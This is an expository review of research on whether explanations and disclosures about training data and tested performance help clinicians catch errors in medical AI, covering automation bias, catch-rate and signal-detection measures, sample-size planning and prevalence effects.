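# Which explanations and data disclosures help users catch errors in medical AI

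## Errors in medical AI and the information that might reveal them

Medical AI systems use patient data to produce advice, which may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a recommended treatment, or text for the record. Some of this advice is wrong, and hospitals usually rely on a clinician, or sometimes the patient, to notice. To help them, developers disclose facts about the system, such as which patients' data it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. They also accompany the advice with explanations that are meant to show why the system gave it. The evidence on how much either helps people catch errors is mixed.

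In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had five radiologists read frontal chest X-rays and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Four of the films came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. The radiologists read these films both without AI and with the label "Normal", which they believed came from an AI program. They missed the cancer in an estimated 2.7% of readings without AI and in 20.7% to 33.0% with the wrong label, depending on how the experimenters presented the result. With only four films and five readers, the margins of error are wide, but the difficulty of the films cannot explain the increase because the films were the same.

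### Five kinds of error

The information that might have helped those radiologists depends partly on why a label is wrong. The simplest case is an isolated misjudgement, where the system is usually right about similar patients but wrong about this one. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) includes real examples from a commercial chest X-ray tool. The software circled nipple shadows, a shoulder blade and blood vessels seen end-on as suspected lung nodules. A radiologist who looked again could identify the harmless structure.

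Other mistakes recur because of what the system learned. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a lung cancer classifier whose explanation for its diagnosis is an artefact outside the lung. Systematic bias can also enter through the label itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, it selected too few of them. When the auditors, who had records from 49,618 patients, simulated using a direct measure of illness instead, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse looking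 at one patient's score would have seen nothing unusual.

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or equipment a model was trained on and those it is now used with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may not fail safely on an unfamiliar input. It may confidently predict a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. Distribution shift may explain the poor performance of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. In the outside test that Sánchez cites, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, the alarm missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The test did not measure the cause, so shift is only one possible explanation. Clinicians had used the alarm without recognising how poor it was,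 which is unsurprising because they see alerts one patient at a time.

A sound model can also make errors when its input is wrong or missing. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues show an underexposed film of a healthy person on which the software flagged possible fluid around the lung, among other things. Another film left out the bases of the lungs, and the software flagged nothing on it. The software flagged a nodule on a second image that covered the missing part, and a CT scan ten months later showed advanced cancer. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events from a US regulatory database, which found problems at every stage of use, including data acquisition. Problems with how people used the devices were more likely to end in harm.

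Language models can fabricate or omit information. A generated note might record an examination that nobody performed, or leave out a drug that the patient takes. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent text can omit critical alternatives, amplify a false premise or convey unjustified certainty. Sánchez cites a test in which clinical experts graded summaries of 184 diseases by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They judged 56.0% sufficient for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Omissions are probably worse than fabrications, since every sentence in the text may be true.

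These types of error overlap. Nipple shadows were a common cause of false alarms in the chest X-ray collection, so a misjudgement that looks isolated to one reader may be a familiar weakness to someone who has seen a few hundred films.

### Information about the data, the model and the case

A user of the same chest X-ray tool might receive three kinds of information. The first is about the training data, which included more than 12,408 abnormal X-rays with nodules or masses, annotated by board-certified radiologists. The second is about the model as a whole, which scores each abnormality from 0 to 100% and flags anything above 15%. The third is about the current case and consists of the circle on the patient's X-ray and the score beside it. Explanations can address the second or third kind. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) distinguishes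 global explainability, which covers the whole model, from local explainability, which covers a single prediction.

An explanation of a single prediction is faithful if it accurately describes what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful because many systems are too complex to read directly, so developers use a second, simpler model to approximate the first one after the fact. Hildt points out that this approximation may misrepresent how the original works. Sánchez adds that these explanations can change when the input changes slightly, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

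Faithfulness is important for detecting shortcuts. If a classifier relies on an artefact outside the lung, an overlay that marks the artefact reveals the shortcut, whereas one that marks a likely-looking patch of lung conceals it. But a faithful explanation of a wrong answer can still look reasonable. Fok and Weld give the example of a scathing film review that software has classed as positive. The software highlights the reviewer's early praise for the special effects. That praise may have driven the output, but a reader who checks only the highlighted words will agree with the wrong classification.

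### When information can expose an error

Information can help a user catch an AI's error only if it looks different when the output is wrong than when it is right. Noticing that difference must also take less effort than redoing the task, since otherwise the user could ignore the AI and, for example, read the X-ray herself.

Both conditions follow from Fok and Weld's argument that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. Their main example is an AI system that answers whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the system also draws its path, she can accept the answer when the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and save her effort for the mazes where it does not. The person and the system together can then perform better than either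 alone, even when the system is less accurate than the person. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the path would still save enough work to help. A line that crosses a wall shows that the path is invalid, but the maze may still have another.

On chest X-rays, too, a positive finding is easier to check than a negative one. A circle around a suspected nodule shows the reader where to look, while the label "Normal" leaves her the whole film to search, just as she would without AI. This may be part of why it is so dangerous when a system fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Marking a region does not always prevent errors either. Bernstein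 and colleagues also put wrong "Abnormal" labels on eight cancer-free films, and radiologists asked for needless scans in 80.5% of readings even when a box marked the suspicious region, compared with 51.4% with no AI.

Facts about the data or the model are the same for every patient, so on their own they can't show which outputs are wrong. The radiologists in Bernstein's study knew that the program scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but they could not tell from this which 12 of the 90 labels were false. Such facts become useful when a user can connect them to something visible in the case. Fok and Weld offer the analogy of a camera's automatic exposure, which errs on snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers know this and override it when they see snow. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a tool misreads underexposed films can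 discount its findings when she sees that a film is underexposed.

As evidence for the argument, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 others, people with AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but the advice and a confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. The pattern is striking and fits the argument, but it is not a strong test, because Fok and Weld classified the published results themselves and only one of the comparisons was medical (sepsis treatment). They are also pessimistic about medicine, which they count among the fields where explanations mostly describe how the model reached its answer and give the user no way to check it.

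An explanation may be useful even if users cannot check it, because it might prompt a second look. Some evidence supports this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps, which are coloured overlays marking the image regions that most influenced the output. When wrong advice appeared before their own reading, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and in 17.8% with them. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer cancers on films wrongly labelled "Normal" when the films labelled "Abnormal" had boxes on them (20.7% against 33.0%), even though the "Normal" films had none. They suggest that the boxes saved effort that the radiologists could then use elsewhere.

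So verification probably doesn't fully explain the gain. But in both experiments the explanations came in the last session, when readers had already seen the same images at least twice, so practice may account for some of it. And if the gain comes from taking a second look, simply telling readers to look again might work as well, but neither experiment included such an instruction.

### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

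All this matters more because clinicians often do not overrule bad suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed it in clinical software. The bias produces what *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* calls omission errors (the user misses a problem that the software did not flag) and commission errors (the user acts on a wrong alert). *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found the bias typically in diagnostic tasks where checking the machine is laborious, which is consistent with the verifiability argument.

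In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

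| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The interface included a heat map, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The map evidently did not prevent these errors, but there was no comparison group to show whether it made readers more or less accurate.

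The size of the drop should be interpreted cautiously. The two columns concern different mammograms, and nobody read the wrongly labelled ones without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect harder images. The AI was simulated, and the answers did not affect any patient's treatment. Errors were also far more frequent, at 12 in 40, than Sánchez considers realistic for systems in clinical use. Frequent errors give readers more chances to be misled, but also more chances to become suspicious. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

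Experience does not always protect to the same degree. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

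Less evidence comes from outside simulated reading rooms. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites one such study, of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

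## How to measure whether users catch errors

The catch rate is the share of wrong advice that users reject. In the electrocardiogram study, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, so their catch rate was three-quarters. A clinician who rejected all advice would have a catch rate of 100%, so a test also needs to measure the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct advice that users reject. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

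A user who rejects wrong advice may still choose a wrong answer. If the only options are "biopsy" and "no biopsy", rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. With a longer list, a doctor may rightly reject pneumonia but then settle on heart failure when the patient has a blood clot in the lung. It is therefore useful to count corrections, where the user replaces wrong advice with the right answer, separately from rejections. The mammography figures from Dratsch and colleagues are corrections, so their radiologists may have rejected wrong suggestions more often than they corrected them.

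Both counts also depend on how well users would have done without AI. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians chose the most important finding from a list, with or without an AI diagnosis that was right about two-thirds of the time. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its diagnosis were right in 27% of cases, and physicians without AI were right in 24%, so the low accuracy was probably due to hard cases rather than severe overreliance. When the AI was right, accuracy was 64% with its diagnosis and 45% without.

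### Two reliance ratios

One way to separate the effect of the advice from the user's own ability is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each participant answer, see the advice, and then keep or change the answer. They discard cases where the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who never changed her mind was relying on the AI or on herself. The remaining cases give two ratios:

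- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, out of all cases where she was initially wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her right answer, out of all cases where she was initially right and the advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person read 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced it. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

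In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer whether or not the advice was correct. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% who kept their answer when the AI was wrong as a sign that they could. With explanations, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, so participants became somewhat more selective, but the increase in the first rate was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

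The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only marked influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only one ratio would have hidden either the gain or the loss.

Discarding the cases where user and AI agree leaves out those where both are wrong, and those patients come to harm too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used simple rates like the catch rate, which count a shared error as overreliance, and ten used the ratios, which leave it out. The catch rate is the better measure of how many errors get through, while the ratios are better for working out whether the advice caused them.

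Asking users for an answer before they see the AI's output may make them more careful than they would be in a clinic where the output is already on the screen. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing readers who see the AI's advice with similar readers who don't, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) does for some of the data it reanalyses. Suppose that 40 of 100 readers without AI get a case wrong, and that 28 of 100 similar readers get it wrong after seeing correct advice. The advice has then corrected 12 of a possible 40 errors, or 30%. This is a group average, so it cannot identify which readers changed their minds.

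### Why accuracy can rise while users catch fewer errors

Many experiments report only the share of final decisions that were correct, which can hide a drop in the number of errors users catch. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. Suppose also that users correct every wrong output they reject, and that rejecting a right output always leads to a wrong decision. Without explanations, users accept 85% of the right outputs and reject 50% of the wrong ones, so they catch 10 of the 20 errors and make 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right outputs and reject 25% of the wrong ones, so they catch only 5 errors but make 81 correct decisions.

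| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 81 |
| False rejection rate | 15% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 25% |

The catch rate halves with explanations, even though accuracy rises from 78% to 81%. A developer could honestly report that explanations improved decisions. But users would have scored 80% by accepting every AI answer, and the explanations have mainly led them to accept more of those answers.

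Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how much harm each type of error does. With explanations, users accept five more wrong outputs and reject eight fewer right ones. If accepting a wrong output does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations increase total harm. A missed cancer presumably does far more than 1.6 times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan.

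Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell two things apart, can separate willingness to accept advice from the ability to judge it. Suppose that each output gives the user some impression of how credible it is. Right outputs seem more credible on average, but the two ranges overlap. The user accepts everything above a certain threshold, and if she lowers the threshold she accepts more right outputs and more wrong ones. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs make, measured in standard deviations:

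d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls. The formula assumes that users' impressions of right outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. A d′ of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong outputs equally often.

Without explanations, d′ in the example is z(0.85) − z(0.50) = 1.04 − 0 = 1.04. With explanations, it is z(0.95) − z(0.75) = 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97. Users now accept more advice, both right and wrong, and are, if anything, slightly worse at telling the two apart. Nearly all of the fall in the catch rate comes from their lower threshold for accepting advice. If d′ had stayed at 1.04 while acceptance of right advice rose to 95%, the catch rate would still have dropped to about 27%.

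In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying signal detection to people who oversee AI. Berger and colleagues then applied it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical and covered skin cancer and colonoscopy. When users' own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which is low, though not directly comparable with the 1.04 in the example because that figure includes cases where the user already agreed with the AI. Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions with explanations or similar aids and found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

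A user with poor discrimination may still be making sensible choices. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual standard, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, lacks a proper statistical basis. If a user cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and the AI is more accurate than she is, she does best by always following it, even though her catch rate will be zero. Telling her how accurate the AI is may change how often she follows it, but only information that differs between right and wrong outputs can improve her discrimination (d′).

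*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several types of data, found a milder version of the invented pattern. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants catch errors.

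### Why ratings of trust are a poor substitute

Asking users whether they trust a system, or find its explanations useful, is much easier than planting errors and counting how many they catch. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot experiment that shows the danger of relying on such questions. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians, recruited online, each read 21 short, fictional patient descriptions with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The AI output was correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and answered three questions about how far they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it, before learning whether it was correct.

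Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. But they still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 50%, so someone who saw only the trust ratings might overestimate how well participants told good advice from bad and acted on it. They also rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations, a false rejection rate of 16.5%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.98, close to that of the invented users without explanations.

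The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four correct ones. In one of the two groups, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation. It's impossible to tell from the averages how many of those 16 were suspicious but accepted it anyway, and how many noticed nothing.

The pilot has several limitations. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and Choudhury and colleagues counted the 50 decisions missing from that group as rejections. The results change little if those decisions are excluded. Participants then accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of correct ones. Nobody verified the participants' credentials. The pilot had no group without AI, and because participants could only accept or reject recommendations, the results do not show how many would have found the right diagnosis. Real decisions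 also involve more options. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of intensive care clinicians who often accepted part of a treatment recommendation, rejected another part or postponed the decision.

Other experiments also find that ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system agreed with it more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement. In the hotel review experiment, explanations made participants more willing to switch to correct advice, but the average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Even if ratings perfectly predicted how often people follow advice, they would not help much, because they would not distinguish following correct advice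 from following wrong advice.

Reviews of the medical literature suggest that researchers seldom measure whether users catch AI errors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Thirty-three measured performance, usually as overall accuracy. Eighteen measured what clinicians did with the advice, for example whether they agreed with it or switched to it. Only 13 separated their results by whether the advice was right, and two measured agreement with wrong advice specifically.

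*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and six checked whether trust matched the system's correctness (some used more than one method). About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, but they used their own definitions of success, which included user acceptance, so that figure is not evidence that clinicians catch errors.

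*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) screened 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 because they included no evaluation with users. It excluded another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge. For example, people without medical training judged breast cancer predictions. Such participants are even more common in the non-medical literature, where 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

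### What a sound test includes

To find out whether an explanation helps, the experimenter should compare users who see the advice with the explanation against users who see the same advice without it. If the comparison group has no AI, any improvement could come from the advice rather than the explanation. A third group without AI can still show how hard the cases are and whether the advice does harm. The experimenter should assign people to groups at random or, if everyone works under every condition, vary the order. Otherwise, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation, as may have happened in the experiments with heat maps and boxes.

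The test cases need to include each kind of error the system is likely to make. For a chest X-ray tool, these might be a nipple shadow marked as a nodule, a diagnosis based on an artefact, and misreadings of films that come from an unfamiliar scanner or leave out part of the lung. For a tool that writes notes, they would include fabricated findings and omissions. An explanation may help users notice the artefact but not the missing part of the lung, and an average over all errors could hide this difference. Where possible, the errors should come from the system's real output, because invented ones may be easier to spot or come with explanations the system would never produce.

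Some errors cannot be detected. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. A test made up mostly of random errors will show a low catch rate for almost any explanation. It helps to have experts check beforehand whether each error can be detected from the case and the information on the screen.

The proportion of wrong advice should be realistic, partly because frequent errors put people on their guard. It was 52% in the nurse pilot, 50% in the hotel review experiment and about a third in the radiology experiment with the list of findings. The proportion can also reverse the conclusion even if users behave in exactly the same way. Take the acceptance and rejection rates from the invented example, and change only the share of AI outputs that are right:

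| Share of AI outputs that are right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| 95% | 83.3% | 91.5% |

The explanations appear harmful when half of the advice is wrong and very helpful when 95% of it is right. The two conditions break even when about 71% of the advice is right. In every row, the catch rate is 50% without explanations and 25% with them. The mix of patients may matter as well. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) links appropriate reliance to class imbalance, where one category is much more common than another, as healthy patients are in screening.

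The results should include the catch rate, the false rejection rate and the share of errors corrected, with separate figures for each kind of error. Overall accuracy can supplement these figures but not replace them. Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings, observed behaviour and measures that link behaviour to correctness, and varying the error rate and time pressure. Trust ratings can help explain why users accept wrong advice. If users distrust the advice but accept it anyway, the obstacle may be workload or the effort of overriding the system. If they trust it fully, they have not seen the error.

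Studies should also report time per case, since checking is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents justify the time it takes. Suppose that an explanation adds ten seconds to each of 1,000 readings and raises the share of errors users catch from 50% to 60%. If 5% of the advice is wrong, users catch five more errors and spend almost three extra hours, or about 33 minutes per additional error caught. That might be worthwhile for missed cancers but not for minor coding mistakes. In Strong and colleagues' review, only nine of the 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes used time as the primary outcome.

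### How many readings a test needs

Realistic error rates make a test expensive, because only wrong advice provides information about the catch rate. Suppose that an experimenter wants to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard formula gives the number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group:

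n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

If 5% of the advice is wrong, each group needs about 7,700 readings to yield 385 decisions made with wrong advice. Estimating the catch rate this precisely for each of five kinds of error would require five times as many of these decisions.

Even this is too optimistic, because the formula treats every decision as independent. A careful radiologist tends to catch more errors than a hurried one, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by different people. A common adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 decisions each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,117 wrong-advice decisions from 56 people, and at a 5% error rate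 each person would have to read 400 cases. Decisions about the same case are also correlated, so showing a few wrong outputs to many readers provides only weak evidence about errors in general. Having each reader work both with and without explanations can reduce the numbers needed, because each reader's results are compared with their own.

Few hospitals could run such a test before buying a product. A practical compromise is to raise the proportion of errors to perhaps 20%, which cuts the 7,700 readings to 1,925, and then use a smaller sample to check whether users become less vigilant when errors occur at a realistic rate. Large effects also require far fewer readings. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 25%, as in the invented example, would take only about 55 decisions with wrong advice per group, before adjusting for correlation.

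Many published experiments are too small to detect subtler effects. The four cancer films in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment gave fewer than 30 decisions per condition, far too few to show whether boxes on other films help readers catch a false "Normal" label. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 papers from their review because the studies had fewer than 30 participants.

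## What to disclose about training data and tested performance

Developers can write down most facts about a system's data and test results once, before anyone uses the system on a patient. This takes less work than explaining every output, and a hospital can read the disclosure before buying the system. However, connecting these facts to a particular patient is difficult.

### Facts about the data and the errors they suggest

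Disclosing where training data came from can help users see that a model may rely on a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. A neural network could identify a film's source more than 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained on the pooled films could score well partly by recognising the hospital. A buyer who sees such different pneumonia rates between sources has reason to suspect that the model will be less accurate at a third hospital than it was in testing.

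Knowing when the training data were collected helps a user suspect distribution shift. A model trained only on records from before 2020 has no Covid-19 cases in its training data. A model trained before a new blood test or treatment guideline was introduced may misinterpret care that is now routine.

A breakdown of the patients by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of illness shows which groups were rare in the training data. If a skin cancer classifier was trained mostly on photographs of pale skin, a dermatologist has reason to check its output on dark skin more carefully. Gaps are often easier to use than totals, because anyone can check the next patient against "no patients under 18". A balanced dataset is only weak reassurance. The algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for illness would have been unfair to Black patients however many of them were in its data, because the fault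 was in the label.

The disclosure should also explain how people labelled the training data. If radiologists labelled the training films from the films alone, they will have missed any tumour they could not see, and a tool trained on their labels will probably miss similar tumours. A radiologist who finds nothing on a film should then take little reassurance from the tool's agreement, since both may miss the same tumours. The agreement is more informative if the labels came from biopsies or later CT scans.

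Disclosing the equipment used and the images excluded can help users anticipate errors caused by poor input. Developers often remove blurred, underexposed or incomplete images before they train and test a model, so the published accuracy may not hold for underexposed or cropped films like those that caused errors in the commercial chest X-ray tool. Removing cases on which experts disagreed also makes a test easier than clinical work, so users who know about this exclusion should expect lower accuracy on borderline cases than the published figure.

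How a vendor is paid can suggest which way its AI will err. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. The figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This does not show that the payment terms caused the errors, but a reviewer who knew the terms would have good reason to check the denials first.

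### Performance by subgroup and site

An average can hide poor performance for a particular group of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on large public collections of X-rays and measured how often the classifiers labelled sick patients as healthy. These missed diagnoses, which are particularly hard for users to catch, were more common among female, Black, Hispanic and younger patients, and among those insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes.

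A label should give the number of patients behind each subgroup figure. If a tool finds 18 of 20 cancers in one group, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. A label that gives only "90%" makes these two results look equally reliable, and a reader could conclude that the tool is safe for a small group when there is too little evidence to tell.

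Developers should also report results separately for each site, including at least one hospital that supplied no training data. Epic's own documents list the accuracy of its sepsis alarm as between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but the outside test described earlier found 0.63. Clinicians who saw only Epic's figures would have had too much confidence in the alarm.

### How the frequency of disease changes a positive result

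Almost every product discloses its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). These two figures alone don't give the chance that a positive result is right, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

Suppose a specialist clinic uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease. The tool correctly flags 180 of the 200 sick patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 positive results are right, or 69%. A general practice then uses the same tool on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease. The tool correctly flags 18 of the 20 sick patients but wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 positive results are right, or about 16%.

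| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Negative results that are right | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The general formula, with p for prevalence, is:

Share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

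A clinician can do the same calculation more quickly with odds. The tool flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. At the specialist clinic, the odds are 1 to 4 before the test and 9 to 4 after a positive result. In general practice, they are 1 to 49 before and 9 to 49 after. If the label gives this multiplier, known as the likelihood ratio, each clinic can work out its own figure. A label that gives only "69% of positive results are correct" misleads any clinic whose patients differ from those in the test.

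The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they often differ. Patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so sensitivity in general practice may be below 90%. Developers should therefore disclose how many test patients had the disease and how advanced it was.

### Why a fact about a group cannot identify the wrong case

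The general practitioner now knows that about 98 of her 116 positive results are wrong, but not which ones. If she dismissed them all, she would catch every false alarm but also send home 18 sick patients whom the tool had found. The prevalence figure gives her a reason to order a second test before treating anyone, but she needs that test, or other information about each patient, to separate the 18 from the 98.

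Facts about subgroups have the same limitation, but they can still help users decide which cases to check. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 photographs of skin. It is wrong on 5% of the 900 that show light skin (45 errors) and 20% of the 100 that show dark skin (20 errors). A dermatologist has time to re-examine 100 photographs and, for simplicity, catches every error in them. She would find 20 errors if she re-examined the photographs of dark skin, but only six or seven on average if she chose photographs at random.

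That is a threefold improvement from a single line on a label. But 45 of the 65 errors are in the group where the tool performs well, and a dermatologist who checks less carefully there could catch fewer errors overall. In the group of 100, the tool is still right 80 times. Ignoring its advice for all 100 patients would make sense only if her unaided accuracy on them were above 80%, assuming all mistakes are equally serious.

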